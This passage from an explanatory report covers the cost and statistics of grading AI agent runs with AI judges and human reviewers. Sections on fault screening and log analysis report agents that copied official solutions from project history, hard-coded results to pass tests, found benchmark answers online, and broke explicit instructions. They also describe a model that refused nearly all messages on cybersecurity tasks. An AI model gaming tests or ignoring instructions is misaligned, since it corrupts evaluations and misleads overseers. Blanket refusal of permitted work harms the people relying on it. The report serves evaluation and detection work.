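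A developer could use the cheaper judge's verdict, rather than its confidence, to decide which runs to pass to the more expensive judge. Sun and colleagues' figures imply that about 22% of Gemini 3 Flash's "success" verdicts were wrong, but only 3% of its "failure" verdicts. If the developer accepted Flash's failure verdicts and had Opus 4.8 check every run that Flash called a success, Opus would read 53% of the runs, and grading the whole set would cost about $55 instead of $100. Accuracy would be at least 88%, compared with 89.7% for Opus alone, and could be higher because Flash would catch some failures that Opus misses. These estimates are calculated from published averages, and nobody seems to have tested this combination of judges on these runs.

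### When a second opinion is worth paying for

Asking the same judge again removes only the errors that vary from one attempt to the next. When Sun and colleagues repeated verdicts with some randomness in the model's output, 6% to 9% of them changed. The judge in *Continual Learning Exam* was much steadier, giving the same answer all three times on 553 of 556 criteria. A majority vote would have tripled the price of grading and changed at most three verdicts. The judge disagreed with people on about 3% of criteria in the main comparison, so nearly all of its errors must repeat each time it is asked.

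Using different judges should help more, provided that their errors are independent. If three judges are each right 90% of the time, a majority is right with probability:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

Sun and colleagues' three best judges were each right on about 90% of runs. A majority vote cost several times as much as the best judge but was only about one percentage point more accurate. The judges tended to fail on the same runs. At least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of runs, but a majority vote is still wrong when the others make the same mistake.

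Combining several verdicts works better for ratings than for yes-or-no judgments on which the judges make the same errors. On RewardBench 2, it was one of the two methods that helped, probably because averaging scores from 1 to 10 reduces noise and breaks ties. A trial on a small labelled sample can show whether it helps on a particular task. If the judges are mostly wrong on the same items, the money is better spent on a clearer criterion or better evidence.

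Disagreement among judges can be more useful than their vote. When Sun and colleagues built a training set for their own judge, they had several strong judges grade each run and kept only the runs with near-unanimous verdicts, about 85% of the total. This makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it works only for developers who can discard runs. In an evaluation, someone still has to decide the disputed cases, and the method doesn't catch errors that all the judges make.

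### Comparing judges on price and accuracy

To help choose a judge, the developer can plot each judge's accuracy against its price per run. A logarithmic price axis is practical because the most expensive setting in OSWorld-Pro costs 26 times as much as the cheapest. The developer can discard any judge if another is at least as good on both measures and better on one. The developer can also do this without a plot, by sorting the judges by price and keeping each one only if it scores higher than every cheaper judge. The comparison should also include cascades and votes, at their full price.

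For ten of the 18 OSWorld-Pro settings, no cheaper setting has an equal or higher step score. Sol at maximum effort is not one of the ten, because the setting below it has the same score and costs $30 less. On the subgoal score, eight settings meet this test, and Sol at maximum effort is the only Sol setting among them.

A judge can pass this test and still not be worth its price. Terra without reasoning costs $80 more than Luna at maximum effort and gets about eight more of the 2,814 subgoals right, a difference that could easily be chance. For someone who only wants to know which subgoals the agent completed, the sensible choices are Luna at maximum effort, at 5 cents per run, or Terra at maximum effort, which costs 51 cents per run and is 2.7 points more accurate.

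The choice of accuracy measure can also change which judges stay on the plot. Sun and colleagues trained a small judge, OS-Shepherd-9B, that costs $1.36 for all 1,019 runs, a little over half the price of Gemini 3 Flash. On the hard runs, its raw accuracy is 60.2% and Flash's is 57.0%, so Flash is dropped from the plot because it is both more expensive and less accurate. But Flash has the higher balanced accuracy, 65.2% to 61.9%, so under that measure both judges stay.

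## How many runs must people read, and which ones?

Even when an AI judge grades every run, people have to read some of them, and how many and which ones depend on the purpose. To estimate an agent's success rate, they need a random sample. To find rare misconduct, they should mostly read suspicious runs. To improve the judge, they should read runs that the judge finds difficult. A sample chosen for one purpose can be misleading when used for another.

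### Estimating a success rate from human readings alone

If people read a random sample and no AI judge is involved, the number of readings they need is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the true success rate, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. The worst case is an agent that succeeds half the time. For a margin of 5 percentage points either way, it takes 385 readings. At half an hour each, that is about 190 hours, or nearly five weeks of full-time work for one person. Halving the margin quadruples the work to 1,537 readings. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time needs only 139 readings for the 5-point margin, because its results vary less.

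To estimate the success rate in a collection of runs, people need to read 278 runs if the collection has 1,000 and 370 if it has 10,000, so its size matters little. Comparing two agents takes far more reading. People would have to read 769 runs by each agent to measure the difference between their success rates to within 5 points, though they usually need fewer if both agents attempted the same tasks.

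These numbers also assume that the runs are independent. If a sample of 384 runs consisted of 16 attempts at each of 24 tasks, it would give a good estimate of how the agent does on those tasks, but a much poorer one of how it would do on new tasks.

### Correcting the judge's average

An AI judge can grade all 10,000 runs, which nearly eliminates sampling error but leaves the judge's bias. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that even if a judge agrees with people on 97% of runs, its average can still be 3 points too high or too low. It could overrate one agent by 3 points and underrate another by 3, which would hide or even reverse a real difference of almost 6 points. In one of the paper's experiments, Llama 3 70B judged ten leading models on a multiple-choice test and ranked them badly out of order, although it answered 79% of the questions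 correctly.

A random sample of human verdicts can remove this bias. The corrected estimate is

judge's average over all runs + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) over the sample

with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Suppose the judge passes 55% of 10,000 runs, and people then read 160 of them at random. They fail 12 runs that the judge passed and pass 4 that it failed. The average difference is (4 − 12) / 160, or −5 points, so the corrected success rate is 50%.

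Survey statisticians have long used this method under the name "difference estimator". Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended it to predictions from any machine-learning model. For an average, their 95% confidence interval is the corrected estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of the differences / n + variance of the judge's verdicts / N)

where n is the number of human readings and N is the number of runs that only the judge has graded. The second term is tiny when N is large. In the example, the margin is 4.9 points.

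The method saves work because most of the differences between human and judge verdicts are zero. If an agent succeeds half the time, the human verdicts have a variance of 0.25. If the judge disagrees with people on 10% of runs, and its errors are balanced between undeserved passes and undeserved failures, the differences have a variance of 0.10. A margin of error of 5 points then takes 154 human readings instead of 385, or 77 hours instead of about 190. A 10% disagreement rate is realistic, since Claude Opus 4.8 misjudged about 10% of the computer-use runs in Sun and colleagues' study. If the errors are mostly in one direction, the number of readings hardly changes, because the correction removes the bias.

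The figure of 154 assumes that the judge has graded a very large number of runs. With only 1,000 runs in total, people must read about 200 for the estimate to hold for future runs of the same kind.

Reviewers should not see the judge's verdict before they give their own. Yin and colleagues point out that methods for choosing what people should label usually assume that people review carefully. In the example, if reviewers accepted half of the judge's mistakes, they would report 8 disagreements instead of 16. The corrected rate would be less accurate, at 52.5% instead of 50%, but would look more precise because the margin would shrink from 4.9 to 3.6 points.

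Another way to correct the average is to measure how often the judge passes good runs and how often it passes bad ones. If it passes 95% of the good runs, 15% of the bad ones and 55% of all runs, the true success rate is (55 − 15) / (95 − 15), or 50%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses these two rates in a more elaborate statistical model, which can also account for a judge being more accurate on some kinds of output than on others. The simple formula is risky if the two rates were measured on a different agent's runs, because the judge may pass one agent's bad runs more often than another's.

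### How many runs should the judge grade?

When human readings are expensive, having the judge grade more runs can reduce the total cost, but only up to a point. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) derive the best share of the judged runs for people to read:

share = √( (judge's price / human price) × D / (V − D) )

D is the average squared difference between the two verdicts. For pass-or-fail verdicts, this is the rate of disagreement. V is the variance of the human verdicts.

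If a judge costs 82 cents per run, as GPT-5.6 Sol does on OSWorld-Pro, and human reviewers cost $50 per run, people should read about 10.5% of the judged runs when D = 0.10 and V = 0.25. To reach a margin of 5 points, the judge must grade about 1,700 runs and people must read 178 of them, for a total of $10,300. Using people alone would cost $19,250. Having the judge grade all 10,000 runs would reduce the number people must read to 158 but raise the total to $16,100.

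Most of the money goes to the human readers, so a much cheaper judge lowers the total cost by a smaller percentage than it lowers the price of judging. GPT-5.6 Luna costs 5.1 cents per run. At that price, the total would fall to about $8,300 if the judge were as accurate as the expensive one. If it disagreed with people on 13% of runs instead of 10%, the total would be about $10,600, slightly more than with the expensive judge. A small improvement in accuracy can therefore be worth a large increase in the judge's price.

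According to the same analysis, the developer should drop the judge and use only people if D is nearly as large as V or larger. If the agent succeeds 95% of the time, V is 0.0475, so even a judge that disagrees with people on only 5% of runs doesn't help.

### The limit on what a judge can save

The simple correction can increase the number of runs people must read. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time and the judge agrees with people on 90% of runs, again with balanced errors. For a 5-point margin, people would need to read 139 runs without the judge, but 154 with the corrected estimate. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adapting to the quality of the predictions, in effect giving less weight to a poor judge. With the best weight, people would need to read 111 runs. In the earlier example, where the agent succeeds half the time, the best weight lowers the number from 154 to 139.

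Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better than this weighted estimate when the verdicts are pass or fail and people read a random sample. Even with unlimited judged runs, people must still read at least 1 − ρ² times the original number of runs, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones.

They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's agreement with people is no higher than the agent's success rate, as when a new agent is as good at its task as the judge is at grading. In that case, the judge can at most halve the number of runs people must read, however many it grades itself. The same limit applies if the judge's agreement with people is no higher than the agent's failure rate. It doesn't apply to the example where readings drop from 385 to 154, because the judge there agrees with people on 90% of runs and the agent succeeds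 on only 50%.

The agreement rate alone is a poor guide to how much a judge saves. At any agreement rate below 100%, there are cases in which the judge saves nothing. For example, a judge that passes every run by an agent with a 90% success rate agrees with people 90% of the time but saves nothing. The saving also depends on which kind of error the judge makes. If the 10% disagreement consists entirely of good runs that the judge rejected, people need to read only 77 runs instead of 111.

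Dorner and colleagues also measured how many human labels an AI judge could save on a multiple-choice test and a chatbot benchmark. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the judge halved the number of labels needed only when the best models of 2024 graded a much weaker one, Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its pass-or-fail verdicts increased the savings somewhat.

These tests were not on agent runs, and the limit is weaker when judging is easier than doing the task. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the agent could in principle cut the number of runs people must read to a quarter. Precise criteria and reference solutions make judging easier, so they can also reduce this number. For open-ended work with no reference solution, it would be unwise to budget for fewer than half the human readings needed without a judge.

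### Reading uncertain runs more often

So far, every run has had the same chance of being read. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) instead give people more of the runs on which the judge is likely to be wrong. To keep the estimate unbiased, they divide each difference between the human and the judge by the probability of selecting that run:

estimate = average over all runs of [judge's verdict + (human verdict − judge's verdict) / selection probability]

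The second part is zero for runs that nobody read. Each run that someone did read is weighted by one divided by its chance of selection, so a run with a 1% chance counts for 100 runs and one with a 5% chance counts for 20.

The best probability of selecting a run for human review is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that run. With pass-or-fail verdicts, this is the square root of the chance that the judge is wrong. If some runs take longer to read, the best probability is also inversely proportional to the square root of the reading time.

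Suppose the judge is confident about 8,000 of 10,000 runs and wrong on 5% of them, and unsure about the other 2,000 and wrong on 30% of those. It is still wrong on 10% overall, so a plain random sample takes 154 readings. With the best selection probabilities, people read 128 runs, of which 79 are confident and 49 uncertain. Each uncertain run is then about 2.4 times as likely to be selected as a confident one. If uncertain runs take an hour to read and confident ones take 20 minutes, they should be only 1.4 times as likely to be selected.

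That saves only 17% of the readings. The saving grows when the errors are more concentrated. If the judge were wrong on 1% of the confident runs and 46% of the others, 72 readings would be enough. Zrnic and Candès report savings of over 80% compared with using human labels alone, but their data came from opinion polls, the census and protein research. Their figure also includes the savings that predictions provide without targeted sampling.

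A simpler version is stratified sampling, in which the developer divides the runs into groups and draws a fixed number at random from each. This works well when there are only a few confidence levels, or when the runs fall into natural groups such as task types.

Without the weights, the estimate would be biased. If the agent in the example succeeded on 57.5% of the confident runs and 20% of the uncertain ones, its true success rate would be 50%. An unweighted count of successes among the 128 runs would give about 43%. Reading only uncertain runs would give 20%, and reading more of them would not bring the figure closer to 50%.

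### When the judge is confident and wrong

Targeted sampling depends on knowing where the judge is likely to be wrong. If a run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of selection and the reviewer finds that the judge got it wrong, that one error counts as 1,000 errors. In a collection of 10,000 runs, it moves the estimated success rate by 10 percentage points. The risk is serious because even strong judges give some wrong verdicts with high confidence.

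Zrnic and Candès limit the damage from confident errors by mixing the targeted selection probabilities with equal ones. Their default, when people label items one after another, is to give each set of probabilities half the weight. With 154 readings from 10,000 runs, every run then has at least a 0.77% chance of selection, so a single confident error can move the estimate by at most 1.3 percentage points.

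*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) uses the data to choose the mix of targeted and random sampling. In one example, from a survey on presidential approval, a model trained on very little data estimated its own uncertainty poorly. Targeted sampling did worse than random sampling, and the mix did better than both. In theory, the right mix is never worse than either method, but this guarantee requires a large sample and a good estimate of the model's errors. A project that reads a hundred runs may not have enough data to find the best mix, so a fixed, equal mix is a sensible starting point.

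### Finding rare faults

A random sample is a slow way to find something rare. If one run in 100 contains a fault, the chance of finding at least one in n random readings is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a fault occurs in 1% of runs, people must read 299 random runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. In general, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance is about three divided by the fault rate, so a fault that occurs in one run out of 1,000 requires about 3,000 readings. At half an hour each, that takes 1,500 hours, possibly to find a single case. If people read 300 random runs and find no faults, they can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%.

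People can find most of the faulty runs with much less reading if they read only the runs an AI judge flags. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs are faulty. The judge catches 80 and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 good runs, or 495. People then have 575 runs to read, which takes about 290 hours. About one in seven of these runs is faulty, compared with one in 100 in a random sample.

People spend most of their reading time on false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of good runs instead of 5%, people would read 179 runs to find the same 80 faults. For screening, reducing false alarms can therefore save more money than using a cheaper judge.

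Finding the faults the judge missed is harder. It missed the other 20, which are spread over 9,425 unflagged runs. By the rule of three, people would have to read about 1,400 of these runs at random for a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the missed faults, or about 1,300 if no run is read twice. Either figure is more than twice the number of flagged runs.

A smaller check gives only a weak guarantee. If people read 300 unflagged runs and find nothing, as many as 94 faults could still remain in the rest, and the judge might have caught anywhere from fewer than half of the faults to all of them. A developer can test the judge more cheaply by giving it runs with known faults, but this shows only how well it catches faults that someone has already thought of.

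### Triage on real agent runs

The largest example of this kind of screening is *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which collected 31,264 runs of tool-using agents. It looked for runs that passed the task's automatic check despite faults such as ignoring an error or changing a file before resolving an ambiguity. A simple score first sorted the runs into low, medium and high risk, based on signs such as failed tool calls, external actions and unresolved uncertainty. An AI judge then labelled the runs in several stages.

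Of the 31,135 runs that passed the automatic check, 2,904 (9.3%) were faulty. Among the 1,904 high-risk runs, 1,765 (92.7%) were faulty. Someone who read only the high-risk runs would miss the other 1,139 faulty runs, 39% of the total, and would greatly overestimate how common faults are among all passing runs.

These figures probably overstate how useful the risk score is. The AI judge could see each run's risk level when it labelled the run, so it may have been more likely to find faults in high-risk runs. Two people independently checked 300 of the runs, and the AI labels matched the final human verdict on 93.3%. But only 25 of those 300 runs were faulty, which is too few to give a good estimate of how many faults the judge missed.

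Liu and colleagues also compared three detectors on 2,646 runs, of which 391 were labelled faulty. Each detector caught 81% of the faulty runs. The table shows how many runs people would have to read with each one.

| Detector | Share of runs flagged | Runs to read | Flagged runs that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, without extra training | 49.8% | 1,318 | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.6% | 1,101 | 29% |
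| Gemma 3 12B, trained on labelled runs | 18.2% | 482 | 66% |

With the trained small model, people had to read about 620 fewer runs than with GPT-5.4, without missing more faults. At ten minutes per run, that saves roughly 100 hours. The comparison somewhat favours the trained model, because the same AI judge labelled both its training data and the test data. The model may have learned to reproduce that judge's tendencies as well as to recognise faults better.

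### Finding faults that nobody has described

A judge can screen only for behaviour that it identifies as wrong. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) give an example in *Hodoscope* from software tasks, where an agent found the official solution in the project's saved history and copied it. When they showed the suspicious action to Claude Opus 4.6, it described looking through the history as a routine step. It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the trick.

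Their tool, Hodoscope, helps people find such behaviour by comparing groups of runs, for example runs by different models on the same tasks. A language model first summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out details of the particular project. The tool then places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together. For each point on the map, it calculates

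density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions

A high value means that one group does something there that the others rarely do. The tool ranks the actions so that people first see those that are distinctive of the group and unlike the ones they have already seen. The ranking doesn't show whether an action is wrong.

With this method, Zhong and colleagues found a flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a software library. The original code was still in the project's history, and some agents copied it. After the benchmark's maintainers fixed the flaw, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost 12 to 13 points each.

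They then measured how many actions a reviewer would have to look at before reaching the first clear case of cheating. The average was 1 action with Hodoscope and 6 with random selection on Commit0, 3 and 29 on a set of software tasks with a similar flaw, and 4 and 91 on ImpossibleBench, where agents can pass only by cheating. The text before the first case amounted to 2% to 5% of one average run.

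These results come from a simulation in which a program recognised the cheating by fixed rules. A real reviewer might watch an agent open the project history and see nothing wrong with it, as Claude did. The measure also covers only the reading needed to find the first case of cheating, not every kind. But Zhong and colleagues' own reviews took less than ten minutes per benchmark, a short time to find a flaw that had inflated five models' scores.

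Hodoscope needs a suitable comparison group. If all the agents cheat in the same way, the cheating does not stand out. Behaviour that occurs in a single run may also be too rare to form a visible cluster. Hodoscope is therefore best at finding new behaviour that one model repeats, while a random sample can still reveal faults that all models share.

### Choosing runs to improve the judge

The best runs to label for training a judge are often those it is least certain about, since a label adds little when it confirms a prediction the judge already makes confidently. *TRACE* (Zuniga, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulated household tasks with inserted faults, training a small statistical model to identify where each fault arose, who was responsible and what caused it. To reach a macro-F1 of 0.65, the model needed 300 labelled runs when trained on those it was least certain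 about, and 400 when trained on randomly selected ones.

At half an hour per run, needing 100 fewer labels would save 50 hours. However, the advantage disappeared as the number of labels grew, and both methods levelled off at about 0.66. The artificial faults were probably cleaner than real ones, and the model was far simpler than a language model. The result supports targeted labelling when reviewers can label only a few runs, but the saving on real agent runs could be quite different.

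Before paying for hundreds of labels, a developer should try giving the judge better instructions. On the 300 human-checked runs in *OpenClawBench*, giving the judge a guide to the fault categories raised F1 from 0.286 to 0.557 for GPT-5.4 and from 0.303 to 0.704 for MiniMax-M3. People still have to read enough runs to write such a guide, but probably far fewer than they would need to train a model.

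Examples in the instructions are less reliable. Zhong and colleagues took six examples of cheating that they had found with Hodoscope and gave them to several judges. With the judges set to raise false alarms on 5% of honest runs, the examples raised the share of cheating that GPT-4.1 caught from 36% to 44%, but lowered the share that GPT-5.4-mini caught from 86% to 58%. The examples may have led the stronger model to look for those tricks and overlook others.

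Developers should test every change to the judge on a separate random sample of runs, because a sample of difficult runs would make the judge look worse than it is. A training set may also contain far more faults than normal use. Liu and colleagues trained their detector on a set in which about a third of the runs were faulty, compared with 15% in the test set.

### A plan for 100 hours

Suppose a team has 10,000 runs, an AI judge that has graded all of them, and 100 hours for human review. At half an hour per run, people can read 200. If the team only wants the success rate, it should choose all 200 at random, for a margin of about 4 points with 10% disagreement. If it also wants to find misconduct and improve the judge, it could divide the hours like this, using the fault rates from the screening example:

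| Runs to read | Number | Hours | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all runs | 100 | 50 | Success rate to within about 6 points |
| Random sample of the 575 runs flagged for misconduct | 60 | 30 | About 8 faulty runs |
| Runs on which the judge is unsure or two judges disagree | 40 | 20 | Labels for improving the judge |

Reviewers should read the random sample first, because the team needs the results to plan the rest. The formulas use the rate at which the judge disagrees with people, and early estimates of that rate are rough. If people disagree with the judge on 5 of the first 50 runs, the true rate could be between about 3% and 22%. If the rate is high, the team should spend more hours on the random sample or look for a better judge.

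If many flagged runs contain the same trick, a program can often search all 10,000 runs for it, which leaves reviewers more time for unfamiliar cases. Comparing groups of runs with a tool like Hodoscope would take only a small part of the 30 hours and could reveal misconduct that the judge doesn't flag.

The team should record each run's chance of selection so that it can also use the targeted readings to estimate the success rate. A flagged run has about an 11% chance of being in one of the first two samples, so it counts for about nine runs. A run that is neither flagged nor difficult has a 1% chance, so it counts for 100. Without these records, the team can use only the 100 random readings to estimate the success rate.

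Unlike the other readings, the random share also gives people a 63% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in one run out of 100, even if neither the judge nor anyone on the team has thought to look for it.

A new version of the agent needs a new random sample, because the judge may make different mistakes on that version's runs. If the judge and human reviewers disagree on 10% of runs, people would have to read about 1,540 runs to estimate the success rates of ten agents to within 5 points each, which would take 770 hours.

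## How does the cost of grading limit evaluation?

An evaluation budget has to cover both running the agents and grading them. In 2025, one pass through all 20 PaperBench papers cost about $8,000 for the agent and $1,320 for grading with o3-mini, so grading was 14% of the total. PaperBench estimated that grading by human experts would cost $1,200 per paper, or $24,000 for all 20, three times as much as the agent.

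The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), led by researchers at Princeton University, compares agents on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) report spending about $40,000 to run the agents 21,730 times, or $1.84 per run. HAL's software then compares the agents' outputs with reference answers, which presumably adds little to the cost. The $40,000 also excludes staff time. Before HAL, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week, which would cost $4,000 at $100 an hour.

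### What it would cost to read every HAL run

A reference answer can show whether an agent succeeded, but not how. To find that out, someone has to read the log, the record of the run. At 30 minutes per run, reading all of HAL's logs would take one person about 10,900 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, an average of 115,000 per run. The table shows what it would cost at late-2026 prices for an AI judge to read every log once and write 5,000 tokens per run.

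| Reader | Per run | All 21,730 runs | Compared with the $40,000 for running the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.9 cents | $630 | 2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 28 cents | $6,100 | 15% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $1.12 | $24,300 | 61% |
| People at $20 an hour | $10 | $217,000 | 5 times as much |
| People at $100 an hour | $50 | $1.09 million | 27 times as much |

The agents probably processed far more than 2.5 billion tokens, because that count seems to leave out much of the history they send again at every step. If the count were complete, the $40,000 would work out to $16 per million tokens, more than the input price of Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model in the study. A judge that reads each log once wouldn't process the repeated history, so 2.5 billion is a reasonable basis for the estimate.

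### Repeated runs multiply the bill

Kapoor and colleagues ran most of their agents only once per task because repeats were too expensive. A single run doesn't show how consistent an agent is. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (EvalEval Coalition, 2026) cites a result from the customer-service benchmark τ-bench in which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to succeed in all eight runs.

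Running each task eight times would raise HAL's bill from $40,000 to $320,000, and the cost of one PaperBench evaluation from about $9,500 to $76,000. HAL's bill covers only running the agents. About $10,600 of the $76,000 for PaperBench is for grading, and the rest is for the agent and its computers. Most of the article's other figures are also for running agents or training models. One example is its estimate of $5,500 for one pass through MLE-Bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, before any extra grading costs.

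Grading costs don't all grow at the same rate. Reading eight times as many HAL runs would cost $5,000 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $195,000 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and would take people 87,000 hours. But people wouldn't need to read eight times as many runs to estimate a success rate from a sample, and they could reuse the rubrics.

### Running fewer tasks

On older tests made up of short-answer questions, evaluators can save most of the money by asking fewer questions. According to the EvalEval accounting, researchers cut the computing needed for HELM, a 2022 collection of language-model tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still got nearly the same ranking of models. The same accounting puts the saving on agent benchmarks at only a factor of 2 to 3.5.

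The agent figure comes from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which proposes running only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. Tasks that nearly every agent solves or fails do little to separate good agents from bad ones. This filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, so the saving is more precisely 1.8 to 3.3 times. Agent benchmarks have less to remove than a test with 14,000 questions, since Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks and HAL's version of the coding benchmark SWE-bench has 50. An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, the software that manages the model's tools and memory, so tasks that separated the old agents well may not suit new ones.

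The smaller set preserves rankings better than scores. When Ndzomga tested agents with a scaffold that was not used to choose the tasks, the best selection methods still ranked 90% of pairs of agents correctly, but the predicted scores explained at most 65% of the variation in the real ones. The rankings are good enough for choosing between two agents, but the scores are not good enough for a safety evaluator who needs to know how often an agent succeeds. Someone also has to pay for the full set first to find out how difficult each task is.

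Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, avoid that expense by choosing tasks from their descriptions alone. One of their methods sorts tasks into categories, for example by software project and length, and takes one from each category in turn. With GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, running 100 of the 500 tasks cost $47 instead of $225, and the success rate differed from the full-set result by 0.8 percentage points. This example is weak evidence for the method, since about one in six random samples of 100 tasks would come just as close. The method had the lowest typical error on five of the ten benchmarks tested. A partial set can save money but cover the wrong groups of tasks, according to *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026).

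To help people find failures to study, Asgari and colleagues had an AI judge pick the tasks that looked hardest. The agent failed 53% of those, compared with 27% of randomly chosen tasks, so this method found almost twice as many failures for the same money. The success rate on the selected tasks would be far too low as an estimate of the agent's overall success rate.

Leaving out a task saves the cost of running the agent on it and grading the run. If the designers choose the tasks before writing the rubrics, they also avoid writing rubrics for the tasks they leave out.

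### What cheap grading misses

When grading is expensive, many evaluators use only tasks that a program can check, or grade only the final product. Others have people read just one run per task, or ask one AI judge for one verdict. Each of these saves money but can hide a different problem. For example, a program can't easily judge whether documentation is clear, and reading one run can't show whether it was typical.

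In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, compared automated checks with human review. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 programming tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers 1.3 hours each on average. The agent's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points).

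METR then picked one run per task at random for review by hand, but had time for only 15 of the 18. None of the 15 could have been merged into the project without substantial further work. Four had passed all the developers' tests, but all four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function that the developers' tests had missed.

The reviewers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes to repair an average run, or 26 minutes to repair one that had passed the tests. Those 26 minutes are a third of the time the developers originally spent, so the agent's work could still be useful. These estimates are rough guesses by people who had not written the original code.

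A review this small can show that test scores overstate how much of an agent's work is ready to use, but it can't show by how much. METR read only four runs that had passed the tests, so the share of such runs that are ready to merge could still be as high as about half.

METR (2026) later paid for a larger review. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, judged 296 code changes by five models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, along with 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human changes. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that had passed the tests. The merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test score.

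To save reviewing time, METR sent the maintainers mostly changes that had passed the tests and counted the others as failures. The maintainers also read 31 changes that had failed, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. Tests elsewhere may be less reliable, as OpenAI notes that tests from open-source projects can be too strict because developers write them to check one particular change rather than every valid solution.

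### What reading the logs has revealed

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, analysed 6,390 runs by nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks. Many of the run logs contain more than 10,000 words. If the logs averaged 10,000 words, one person would need about 4,400 hours to read them all.

The institute's staff instead read a sample of failed runs from ten tasks and noted anything that suggested a fault. They then used simple programs to measure the length of every log, count the tool calls and search for particular phrases. Finally, GPT-4.1 checked the messages in a small subset for statements such as requests for more information.

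The cheap methods were enough to find the most serious problem. About 30% of one model's logs were roughly 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were refusals to do the task. These runs counted as failures in the success rate, although they don't show whether the model could have solved the tasks. Other models made a first attempt, then gave up and asked the user for help.

The AI check cost about £300 for 90 failed runs and ten statements, or £30 per statement. At that price, checking all 6,390 runs would cost about £2,100 for one statement and £21,000 for ten. These estimates are probably too high, because the 90 runs had used up their full allowance of 2.5 million tokens, so they were probably longer than most. The check was expensive because it needed a separate call for every message and every statement. The institute had first tried giving the model whole logs,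 but found the results less reliable.

Kapoor and colleagues made more use of AI, having GPT-5 examine 2,184 HAL runs, a tenth of the total, through Docent, a tool for searching agent logs. For 1,634 of these runs, they asked about six kinds of behaviour, including instruction violations, failed tool calls and shortcuts. Reading 1,634 logs of average length six times each would have cost about $1,400 at GPT-5's 2025 input price, not counting output or the work of refining the questions.

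In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests, or used the wrong credit card to book a flight. On two benchmarks, agents broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failed tasks.

Reading the logs also revealed that one agent for τ-bench came with example conversations that mistakenly included real test tasks. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent $1,000 on runs with this agent and had to discard the results. Having an AI read the first ten logs would have cost a few dollars and might have prevented most of that loss.

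Human reviewers checked 116 of the runs that GPT-5 had flagged and confirmed between 87% and 100% of the flags, depending on the question. They didn't measure how many cases GPT-5 had missed, because misses are much harder to check for in long logs. The cost of human review therefore also limits how well evaluators can measure the accuracy of their AI judges.

A few human corrections can change an evaluation's conclusion. CORE-Bench, one of HAL's benchmarks, asks agents to reproduce research results. According to the *HAL* website from Princeton's SAgE team, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with new agent software, especially after people corrected a few grading errors by hand. The team then declared the benchmark solved.

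### Is reading logs cheaper than running more evaluations?

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that a judge has less to process than the agent it grades, because the agent has to process its history at every step, while the judge needs to read the finished record only a few times.

Having an AI judge read a run often costs less than running the agent again. An average HAL run cost $1.84, which would pay for 63 readings by GPT-5.6 Luna but fewer than two by GPT-6.2 Astra. On OSWorld-Pro, a reading by GPT-5.6 Sol costs far less than another run by a Sol agent, but more than another run by a Luna agent. The saving therefore depends on the judge not being much more expensive than the agent.

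Half an hour of human review costs as much as five more HAL runs if the reviewer is paid $20 an hour, or 27 more if the reviewer is paid $100 an hour.

Kirgis and colleagues discuss the objection that powerful models may have to read very long logs several times while the evaluator refines the rubric. A million-token log costs at least $8 to read with GPT-6.2 Astra, so five trial readings of 50 such logs would cost at least $2,000 before the real analysis begins. They reply that the information is still worth the price. They also acknowledge that log analysis is not standard practice, partly because doing it well takes a lot of time and money.

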